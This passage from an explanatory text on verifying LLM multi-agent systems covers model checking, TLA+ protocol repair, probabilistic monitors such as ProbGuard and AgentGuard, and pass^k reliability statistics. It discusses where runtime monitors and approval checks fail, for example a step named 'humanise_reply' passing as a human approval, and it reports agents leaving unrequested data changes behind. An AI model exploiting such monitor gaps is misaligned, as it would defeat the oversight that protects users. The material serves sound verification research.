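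A third remedy represents whole sets of states by formulas. The formula "both agents have read 'owed'" describes nine refund states, and would describe far more if each state held more data. Clarke and Lerda explain how binary decision diagrams, a compact format for such formulas, let a checker compute the predecessors of a whole set in one operation. However, the diagrams are exponentially large for some sets.

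Holzmann measured the combined effect of better algorithms and hardware on the verification of a model of an experimental telephone switch. A full verification took seven days in 1980 and seven seconds about two decades later, a speedup by a factor of 86,400. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, hardware would account for a factor of roughly 10,000 of that speedup. Partial-order reduction was one of the changes that reduced the memory required.

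### Searching only up to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of a given length k. It writes the question as one logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

Init is true of starting states, Step is true of pairs of states linked by a transition, and Bad is true of states that violate the property. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample. If not, the checker increases k and tries again. For the double refund, the formula has no solution for k from 0 to 3 but has one at k = 4.

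A search that finds no counterexample can stop once it has covered enough steps to prove the property for all executions. Every reachable state of the refund system is at most six steps from the start, so finding nothing up to k = 6 would be enough. Clarke and Lerda call such a limit the completeness threshold and note that the limits researchers can compute are often too large for a search to reach. A search that stops before the limit can still prove that a bad execution exists, but if it finds none, it rules out only short ones.

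### What a simplified model proves about the system

No search can cover every possible content of an agent's context window, so every model of an agent system is a simplification. Holzmann warns that a wrong simplification can produce false error reports or hide real errors. Which of these can happen depends on whether the model adds executions or leaves some out:

| Model | Result for all executions of the model | Result for some execution of the model |
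|---|---|---|
| Includes every execution of the system, and perhaps others | also holds for the system | may fail for the system |
| Includes only executions of the system, but not all of them | may fail for the system | also holds for the system |

The all-path result in the first row follows from the subset argument that separated LTL from CTL. The one-path result in the second row holds because every execution of that model is also an execution of the system. This assumes that the model's basic facts, such as "paid twice", match those of the system.

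Replacing a language model with a free choice between "pay" and "stop" adds executions. If the orchestrator turns every real reply into one of those two, a safety property proved for the simplified model also holds for the real system. Assuming that the payment service always answers removes executions. A double payment found under that assumption is real, but finding none doesn't rule out a double payment after a lost reply. Many models both add and remove executions, and then neither proofs nor counterexamples automatically carry over to the real system.

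Either kind of simplification can give the wrong result for mixed requirements such as AG EF(finished). Removing executions can delete the only way to finish, and adding executions can create a way to finish that the real system lacks.

Extra executions also cause false alarms. Suppose the shop has made reading, paying and writing a single step, but the model leaves out the record to save space. The checker then reports that both agents can pay, although the real B would find "refunded" and stop. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a tool tests whether the reported execution is possible in the more detailed system. If it isn't, the tool adds back the detail that rules it out (here, the record) and searches again.

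### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers already write something close to a finite model. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let them define an agent's work as a graph, in which the nodes are model calls, tools, routing decisions or human approvals, and the edges show what may come next. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts these graphs automatically from four frameworks and checks them before the agents run.

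In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so tests that use only urgent emails pass. The tool finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

To check rules about order, the tool converts each policy into a small automaton and searches the pairs of graph node and automaton state, much as an LTL checker does. The largest search in the evaluation covered 24 pairs. It found one violation, a missing human review after an email draft, that did not appear in ten random runs of the same workflow. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

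Five of the 18 test workflows had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these figures show what the checker can detect, not how common such defects are. The checker tests for human approval in two ways. The basic test looks only for an approval step anywhere in the graph. The stronger, optional test deletes all approval steps and checks whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it is not, every path to that tool passes through an approval step. In LangGraph, the checker recognises approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so a model call named "humanise_reply" could make an unguarded path look guarded.

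The graph ignores the conditions on routing decisions, so it contains paths that the agent may never take. These extra paths cannot hide a violation of a rule such as "never call the delete tool", but they can hide a failure of AG EF(exit), the check that every node has a path to an exit. For example, if a reviewing step leads to the exit only when a score reaches 11 out of 10, the graph still contains a path to the exit and the check passes, although the workflow never ends. Some policies are also weaker than they look. The rule "draft → F review" is violated only when a second draft occurs before a review, so a workflow that drafts one email and ends without a review satisfies it.

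The search follows one position through one graph, so none of its states contains two running workflows. Two copies of a workflow that reads, pays and writes would each pass, even if they could interfere with each other when run together. The same limit applies to tools that build a model from the log of a finished run and then check it exhaustively, because the model contains only the path that run took.

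### Repairing protocols with counterexamples

To find races and deadlocks, a checker has to represent several agents at once. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for protocols written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given a task in English, Claude first lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the message channels between them, with the labels each channel may carry. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to pseudocode. Software translates the PlusCal into TLA+, Lamport's specification language, and the model checker TLC searches the resulting specification.

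The protocol contains an either/or branch wherever an agent makes a judgement. For example, a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for changes, and TLC explores both outcomes with every order of the other agents' steps. It explores both even though a real reviewer might approve 99 drafts in 100.

TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never all get stuck, and that no held locks or unread messages remain at the end. To keep the model finite, each channel normally holds at most three messages. TLC reports an execution that needs a fourth as a violation instead of ignoring it. When TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the failing execution and revises the PlusCal code. This repeats until TLC finds no violations.

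Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks of their own design, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty with three to seven agents. All 48 protocols eventually passed, with no more than four repairs each. Thirty (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The verified models had between 30 states and 7.7 million, and TLC searched each in under a minute.

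Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. Two mistakes accounted for 13 of these:

- In seven cases, an agent chose which message to wait for before knowing which would arrive. If it waited for "approved" and the reviewer sent "revise", it waited forever. The repair made choosing and receiving a single step. This matches the real system only if the running agent can also wait for either message at once.
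- In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after a fixed number of messages, although another agent might still need to retry.

The largest protocol, for writing a survey paper, had the second mistake. Its data analyst finished after answering one request from each of four researchers. If the reviewer then asked a researcher for changes, the researcher sent the analyst a new request that nobody would read. The reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. After two repairs, the analyst and the reviewer kept working until each researcher had reported that it was done.

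All nine tasks that used only locks passed immediately, including the classic problem of seven philosophers who share seven forks. The standard textbook solution is for everyone to take locks in the same fixed order. The mistakes came from messages combined with retries and branches.

Five of the repairs shortened searches that took too long, either by lowering the limit on messages or by simplifying the retries in the model, while the simulated task kept the full retries. The search then leaves out some executions of the real task, so a protocol that passes for all executions of the model has a result that doesn't fully apply to the real task. Xia and colleagues raised the message limit from three to five and seven on five hard tasks, and four still passed. The fifth, a flexible manufacturing task, took more than five minutes at every limit, including the original limit of three. The five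 tasks did not include the one with the most channels.

### How the verified protocols performed at run time

After verification, each agent receives its own PlusCal steps in its instructions. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents:

- In the monitored version, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that uses an undeclared channel, lock or label.
- In the mediated version, a central program carries out all lock and message operations for the agents.
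- In the prompt-only version, agents have the same tools and protocol-based instructions, but the monitor checks only that a tool exists.
- In the chat-only version, agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

They ran every task in all four versions, with zero, one or two injected faults, three times each and with two models, for 3,456 runs in total. The results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, were:

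| Version | Runs with deadlock or livelock | Tool calls blocked by a busy resource | Runs that met all objectives | Average share of objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 8.8% | 3.2% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Mediated | 4.5% | 1.9% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 7.3% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 61.2% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediated version had the fewest such failures, but it finished little more than half as many runs as the monitored version. This was because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, while the monitored agents could look for another way to finish.

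With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated versions and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing about half of the loss. But the prompt-only agents also had the protocol in their instructions, so the difference is better evidence that enforcing a protocol helps than that verifying it does. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations with the stronger model and 2,350 with the weaker one.

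In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran two protocols for each of 15 tasks, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both with the monitor. Over 270 runs, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% with the failed protocols to 14.1% with the verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without faults. This fits the mistakes TLC had found, such as a missing response to a retry, which does no harm until something has to be retried. Results were mixed on tasks whose original problem was a slow search.

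One of the failed protocols, for merging software features, could deadlock. A developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the testing agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this deadlock, but none of the nine test runs ended in deadlock or livelock. The runs met 79.2% of their objectives with one fault and 70.8% with two, while the repaired protocol met all of them.

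### Why failures remained after verification

TLC had shown that the verified protocols could not deadlock, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs in the main comparison ended in deadlock or livelock. This happened mainly because the monitor does not enforce the order of steps. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order passes every check and can still block another agent. The running system therefore has executions that the TLC model lacks, and a result for all executions of the model does not cover them.

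The rule that two agents never hold the same lock did extend to the running system, because the locks make a second agent wait. The monitored and mediated versions had no lock violations, compared with 879 in the chat-only runs of GPT-5 mini. To extend the deadlock guarantee as well, Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor track each agent's place in its protocol. The monitor could then reject out-of-order steps, though this might also give agents less freedom to work around a failed tool.

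The other reason is that TLC checked only safety properties. Two agents that return a draft to each other forever never deadlock, so the deadlock check passes. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because such loops can be legitimate. A reviewer may keep rejecting bad work, so requiring every execution to finish would rule out correct protocols. A reasonable compromise would be to check AG EF(finished), which allows endless rejection as long as the agents could still finish from every state they reach. But TLC is built for linear-time properties, so this check would need another tool or the kind of possibility proof that Lamport described.

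### Excluding deadlocks without a search

A developer can write one description of the whole exchange between agents and derive each agent's program from it, instead of writing the programs separately and searching for deadlocks. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) takes this approach. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. The paper's language describes sets of these charts with four main constructs: a message, a local action, a conditional and a loop. Local actions include model calls, tool calls and human decisions, and may return any value of the right type. Every conditional and loop has an owner, the agent that decides which branch to take or whether to continue the loop.

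Deriving the separate programs involves adding messages between agents as well as copying out each agent's part. In one example, a planner sends its plan to an executor and may also send it to a reviewer. The executor's result and the reviewer's critique, if there is one, then go to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator takes whichever message arrives first, it may receive the result before the critique and be unable to continue correctly. It can't always wait for a critique, because there may not be one. In the derived programs, the planner therefore tells every agent involved which branch it has chosen, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait.

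Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs never deadlock and that, apart from these extra messages, they can carry out exactly the exchanges in the original description. The proof assistant Lean checked every result. The method needs no search, so the number of states doesn't matter. Unlike the guarantee in TraceFix, this one doesn't limit the number of waiting messages.

Bollig and colleagues define deadlock freedom to mean that every partial execution can be extended to a complete one, which has the form AG EF(complete). This doesn't guarantee that every execution finishes. They assume that loops end, and they leave to future work the case of a model call that never returns.

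The guarantee also applies to descriptions that a language model writes while the system is running. In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents, with ten runs per model and up to eight attempts per run. Three of the models, including GPT-4o mini, never produced a valid description. The other three, all GPT-4 models that newer ones have replaced, produced 28 in total. All 28 ran to completion, but only 22 gave the right answer. In the other six, the model had misapplied a rule about division by zero, an error that deadlock freedom does not rule out.

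Deadlock freedom would not rule out the double refund either. If agents A and B each have a local action that pays the customer, both can pay, and every message still arrives. The shop could instead give the payment tool to a third agent, a cashier, and have A and B send it requests. The cashier would handle one request at a time, so no other agent could act between when it reads the record and when it pays. Its code would still have to refuse the second request, and showing that it does would require a separate proof or search.

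## Probabilities from models and from repeated runs

An exhaustive search finds that 18 of the refund system's 20 executions pay the customer twice. The shop can't tell from this how often this will happen. To find out, engineers can add probabilities to the model and calculate the chance of a double payment, or run the system many times and count how often one occurs.

### Markov chains and probabilistic CTL

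A discrete-time Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability. P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, a condition called the Markov property. The probability of a finite sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

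Suppose a fair coin picks which refund agent moves next while both still have steps to take. The customer receives a single payment only if the same agent makes the first three moves. This has probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so a double payment has probability 3/4. This is lower than the 90% share of executions that end in a double payment, because the coin does not make all executions equally likely. Each correct execution has probability 1/8, while the 18 bad ones average 1/24.

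A model checker finds the same number by solving one equation per state. Let x(s) be the probability of an eventual double payment from s, and write states as pairs of positions, as in the search. Once both agents have read "owed", x is 1. If one agent has finished before the other reads, x is 0. The rest follows:

x(2, 0) = ½ · x(3, 0) + ½ · x(2, 1) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½

x(1, 0) = ½ · x(2, 0) + ½ · x(1, 1) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾

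x(0, 0) = ½ · x(1, 0) + ½ · x(0, 1) = ¾

If the coin is biased and picks A with probability p, the answer becomes 3p(1 − p), which is 27% for p = 0.9 and about 3% for p = 0.99. The possible executions are the same in each case, so every CTL formula has the same truth value, even though the risk falls from 75% with a fair coin to about 3% with p = 0.99.

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) can express such claims. It replaces the quantifiers A and E with an operator P that carries a bound:

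state formulas: f ::= p | ¬f | f ∧ f | P≥q[ψ] | P≤q[ψ]

path formulas: ψ ::= X f | f U f

F and G are the same abbreviations as before, and bounds can also be strict, as in P>0. P≤0.01[F(payments = 2)] means that the probability of a double payment is at most 1%. P=?[ψ] makes the checker compute the probability that ψ holds.

### Probability zero and impossibility

A property can hold with probability 1 and still fail on some path. Suppose a payment service is busy on each attempt with probability 1/2, independently of earlier attempts, and the agent retries without limit. The probability of n busy replies in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so P≥1[F paid] is true. AF paid is still false, because an execution in which the service is busy forever is possible, even though it has probability zero.

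In a finite chain, the difference appears only for some kinds of claim:

| PCTL claim | Related CTL claim | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| P>0[F p] | EF p | equivalent |
| P≥1[G p] | AG p | equivalent |
| P≥1[F p] | AF p | the CTL claim is stronger |
| P>0[G p] | EG p | the PCTL claim is stronger |

The first two rows match because a finite stretch of execution settles whether p has occurred or failed, and every possible finite stretch has a probability above zero. A double payment with probability zero in a finite chain is therefore impossible in that chain. Path guarantees and probabilities can differ for liveness, because a payment is never made only in an infinite execution, which can be possible and still have probability zero.

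The exact probabilities don't affect any row, as long as each possible step has a probability above zero. They can matter when the number of states is infinite, as it may be for an agent whose context grows with each failure. Suppose the agent's chances of success on successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Success is possible on every attempt, but the probability of never succeeding is (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)… = 1/2.

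### Leaving some choices open

If nobody knows how a scheduler makes its choices, treating them as random with fixed probabilities is a poor model. A Markov decision process (MDP) can leave such choices open while using known probabilities elsewhere. In each state, a rule called a policy or scheduler picks an available action, and that action's probability distribution determines the next state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which a property has a single probability. Because this probability can differ between policies, a checker computes its minimum and maximum over all of them.

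For the refund, the minimum probability of a double payment is 0, because the scheduler can let A finish first, and the maximum is 1, because it can let both agents read first. This range adds no information to the AG and EF verdicts, but it becomes useful when the system has a defence with a known failure rate. Suppose the payment service rejects a second refund on the same order, but its duplicate check fails once in 1,000 times. The range is then 0 to 0.001, and the shop can state P≤0.001[F(payments = 2)], which treats timing as demonic, so that it holds for every possible order of steps, and the service's failures as probabilistic.

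### A chain learned from traces

Someone has to supply the probabilities, and for an agent they usually come from past runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain from recorded traces and use it to warn of trouble ahead. A domain expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state of the chain. The tool then counts how often the traces move from state i to state j and estimates

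P(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the count for that step, nᵢ is the count for all steps out of i, and kᵢ is the number of steps out of i that the expert considers possible. The added 1 gives a small probability to possible steps that no trace happened to contain. Without it, "never observed" would become "impossible".

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current state and computes P=?[G ¬unsafe], the probability of staying safe from there on. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

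| Response and threshold | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented most of the unsafe behavior because it prevented most of the work from being done. Warnings gave a better trade-off between safety and completed work, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

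A second experiment used a self-driving system that contains no language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead at θ = 0.3, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at θ = 0.7. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The 38.66-second figure deserves little weight, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every safe drive will also raise early alarms on dangerous ones.

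ProbGuard comes with an error bound of the form

Pr(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and colleagues calculate that the learner needs between 185 and about 100,000 traces to keep the error within ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, depending on the domain and the strength of the guarantee. They used 30 per scenario and present the experiments as a test of usefulness without certification. The lower figure is also the number of traces needed to estimate a single proportion under Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 185 with δ = 0.05. By the same formula, 30 traces give a margin of about ±0.25. An error of 0.001, which a shop might want for double payments, would require 1.8 million traces.

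These probabilities assume the Markov property, which the expert's choice of facts can break. For example, the shop's monitor might record only the status of the order, the number of payments and whether any agent is still working. In the state "refunded, one payment, one agent working", a second payment is certain if the working agent has already read "owed" and impossible if it hasn't read the record yet. Under the fair coin, the agent has already read "owed" in 60% of the runs that pass through this state, so the learned chain gives a 40% chance of staying safe in both cases. With θ = 0.3 the monitor doesn't interrupt runs that are certain to end in a double payment, and with θ = 0.5 it interrupts harmless runs. More traces would make the 40% more precise but wouldn't separate the two cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover errors from an inadequate choice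 of states.

### A model learned while the agent works

AgentGuard, the monitoring framework described earlier, learns an MDP and updates it as the agent works. Its states are stages of a task, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug", and its actions are tool calls. The developer defines both in a configuration file. After each batch of events, AgentGuard re-estimates the transition probabilities and sends the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm computes figures such as the maximum probability of reaching a fix and the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes.

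Koohestani demonstrates the design on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, but does not report how accurate the predictions are. In one illustration, the agent follows a hypothesis with a code search 75% of the time and a search for similar calls 25% of the time.

In an MDP, the maximum is the probability of a fix under the best possible choice of tools, though Koohestani treats it as simply the likelihood of a fix. Suppose a code search led to a fix 40% of the time and a search for similar calls 80% of the time. The maximum would be 80%, but an agent that chose between them in the proportions above would succeed only 50% of the time. A cautious operator would use a Markov chain of the agent's actual tool choices to predict the probability of success, and the minimum over all choices as a guaranteed lower bound.

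A model learned online can follow changes in the agent's behaviour. But its early estimates come from very few events, and an error bound proven for a fixed chain doesn't apply to a process that keeps changing.

### Checking a language model's decisions exactly

If the environment is already an MDP with known probabilities, a checker can ask the language model directly what it would do. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that turns each state s into a prompt I(s), sends it to the model f, and parses the reply into an action with a function O. The policy is therefore

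π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the model for one action, adds the states this action can lead to, and repeats the step for each new state. The resulting Markov chain contains only the states reachable through the model's decisions, and Storm computes exact probabilities on it.

They tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in three simple environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid to reach a goal without falling into the water. Four of the models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it also never reached the goal, because its chain had only four states and the goal is six moves away. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. Today's models are far stronger, so the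 method is more interesting than the scores.

The exactness depends on two conditions. The policy must be memoryless, so the model sees only the current state. The model must also always give the same reply to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues arranged by fixing the random seeds on a local machine. A model on a shared server can break the second condition even at temperature zero, because its rounding errors depend on other users' requests. The chain then describes only one set of replies that the model might have given. Computing time is another limit, because every reachable state requires a call to the model. One reasoning model did not finish the largest task, a simulated stock market, within five hours.

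*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also applies model checking to the generated text itself. Each partial text is a state, and each next token is a step with the probability the language model assigns to it. Since a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps only the most likely ones at each step. It adds tokens until their total probability reaches a limit α or their number reaches k, then groups the rest into a single end state.

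After the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma 7B produced text close to the original within five tokens with probability 0.33, and the smaller Gemma 2B did so with probability 0.06. After "The player won because", Mistral 7B produced a male-gendered word with probability 0.0365 and a female-gendered one with probability 0.0030. The Mistral check needed about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours for five tokens of text.

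These figures are lower limits, because the discarded tokens might also lead to the text. With α = 0.8, as in the gender test, five steps may retain as little as 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the total probability, or less if the limit on the number of tokens takes effect first. A result above zero therefore proves that the model can produce such text, but a result of zero does not prove that it can't. In a two-token comparison, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased one estimate from 0.004 to 0.005. An agent's tool call may come after thousands of tokens, far more than this method can handle.

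### pass@k and pass^k

Counting successes over repeated runs needs no model of the agent at all. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task with probability ρ on each run, and the runs are independent. All k runs fail with probability (1 − ρ)ᵏ, and all k succeed with probability ρᵏ. This gives two measures:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, the probability of at least one success in k runs

pass^k = ρᵏ, the probability of k successes in k runs

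With ρ = 0.9 and k = 20, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is 12%. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

In practice ρ is unknown. Given c successes in N runs, an evaluator can imagine drawing k of those runs and count the draws that qualify. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the resulting estimates, which are correct on average:

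pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. A simpler estimate of pass^k is (c/N)ᵏ, but it is too high on average. For an agent that passes 19 of 20 runs, this estimate gives 0.95²⁰ = 36% for pass^20, although one of those runs failed.

The difference between the two measures is large in current systems. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. An agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. Each model attempted every task 20 times:

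| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) | Reported pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 7.5% |

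Li and colleagues describe their pass^20 figures as the simpler, upward-biased estimate. The last column uses their counts of tasks passed in all 20 runs, which are safer for comparing models. Kimi-K3, for instance, passed 68 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra is over three times as likely to pass all 20 runs of a task. Astra tends to pass either every run of a task or none, while Kimi-K3 often passes some runs and fails others. If Kimi-K3 had a 57% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.0015%, so nearly all of its perfect scores come from tasks where its success rate is much higher. Because success rates vary across tasks, evaluators have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results.

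Training can raise an agent's average success rate without clearly changing pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the average success of Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%. According to Milletarì and Kundu, the trained and untrained versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 and were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. Training mostly made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

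Other kinds of agent show the same gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues found that an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld's desktop tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. They also ran three open models at temperature zero with the deterministic routines that remove rounding differences. Consistency improved for two models and worsened for the third. All three still succeeded less often on three runs in a row than on one, so part of the variation comes from something other than sampling. Rewriting vague instructions helped more reliably, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45% to 58%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's success rate on software engineering tasks fell from 43.5% for single runs to 29.2% when it had to succeed in three runs out of three.

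Both measures describe runs drawn from particular test conditions, so neither is a path guarantee. One successful run proves the one-path claim, but no number of sampled runs can refute that claim or prove the all-path claim. Even pass^k = 100% for every k would mean only that failure has probability zero under those conditions.

Thinkingbox gives each run its own copy of the database and only one agent, which keeps the runs independent but also means that no run can contain the double refund in the refund example. Two agents that each pass all 20 runs alone can still pay the same customer twice when they work at the same time.

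Of almost 80,000 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 81% had ended normally after a tool call that changed some data, and 43% had left behind a change that the task did not call for. An evaluation that relied on the agent's closing message instead of checking the database would have counted many of these runs as successes.

### What clean tests show

Milletarì and Kundu warn that passing every run doesn't establish that an agent's true probability of success is one. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in this case, as if the success rate were known exactly.

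A better question is how large the failure rate p could be without making the clean record surprising. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. For a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day, that bound allows almost 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A task passed in all 20 runs of Thinkingbox could still have a failure rate as high as 14%.

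Now suppose the two refund agents rarely overlap. Agent A reads first, and B can do damage at two points: between A's reading and paying, and between A's paying and writing. If B reads the record with probability 0.001 at each point, the probability of a double payment is 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2% per run. The probability that 300 tests all miss it is

(0.999²)³⁰⁰ = 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

So the shop's tests will more likely than not all pass, even though the system pays twice on about one order in 500. The shop would need 1,498 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

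The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. Running 15 test cases 20 times each produces 300 runs, but it doesn't sample 300 customers. Milletarì and Kundu express this for an average over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error is 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

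Conditions also change in real use. If the model vendor's service slows down, A waits longer between reading and paying, and B has more time to act in between. An attacker can choose the worst moment, and then no number of ordinary tests can bound the probability of failure.

### Testing schedules on purpose

Waiting for an unlucky order of tool calls wastes most of the tests. Since the orchestrator carries out the agents' tool calls, a test program can take its place and decide which call goes next. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step exposes the double refund in three runs out of four. But coin tosses rarely expose a bug that needs one agent to work undisturbed for a long time. If a fault appears only when A completes 20 steps before B's first, they expose it in about one run in a million.

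Probabilistic concurrency testing, a method that Burckhardt, Kothari, Musuvathi and Nagarakatte published in 2010, copes with both cases. It classifies a bug by its depth d, the smallest number of conditions of the form "this step comes before that one" that are enough to cause it. For n agents that take at most k steps in total, each test works as follows:

1. Give the agents different priorities in random order.
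2. Pick d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the agent with the highest priority among those that can move. At each change point, drop the running agent's priority below all the starting ones.

If the program has a bug of depth d, each test finds it with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

Roughly, the right agent has the lowest priority with probability 1/n, and each change point falls in the right place with probability 1/k. The fault that needs 20 undisturbed steps has depth 1, because it occurs whenever A's last step comes before B's first. With two agents, each test therefore finds it with probability at least 1/2.

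The double refund has depth 2, since A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes. With n = 2 and k = 6, each test is guaranteed at least a 1/12 chance of finding the bug. The actual chance is 1/3. Whichever agent starts, the customer is paid twice if the change point comes just after that agent reads or just after it pays, and these are two of the six possible places. Even at the guaranteed rate, 35 tests find the bug with 95% probability, compared with 1,498 under the shop's natural timing. These rates measure how well the tests find the bug, so the shop can't use them to predict how often customers will be paid twice.

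A clean series of such tests isn't a proof, but it supports a more definite claim than ordinary clean runs do. If the refund program had a bug of depth 2, the probability that 300 tests would all miss it is below one in 100 billion. Deeper bugs are much harder to exclude. With three agents, 100 steps and a bug of depth 3, each test is guaranteed only to have at least a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding the bug, so 95% confidence takes about 90,000 tests.

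That many calls to a language model would be expensive, so a tester would probably record the model's replies once and replay them under different schedules. Replay also ensures that only the schedule varies from test to test, as the guarantee assumes. But a recorded reply applies only to the situation that produced it. If a new schedule lets B read "refunded" where the recording has "owed", the tester needs a new reply from the model, and the result again depends on how likely that reply is.

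## Experiments with monitors that block unsafe tool calls

Tests can reveal a bad order of steps before it affects customers, while a monitor checks the agents as they run. It intercepts each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. Since 2025, several groups have built monitors for language-model agents and measured both how many violations they prevent and how much work the agents still complete. The results look contradictory. In one study, agents with a monitor almost never finish a task safely, and in others they finish more tasks than they did without one.

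### What a monitor can enforce

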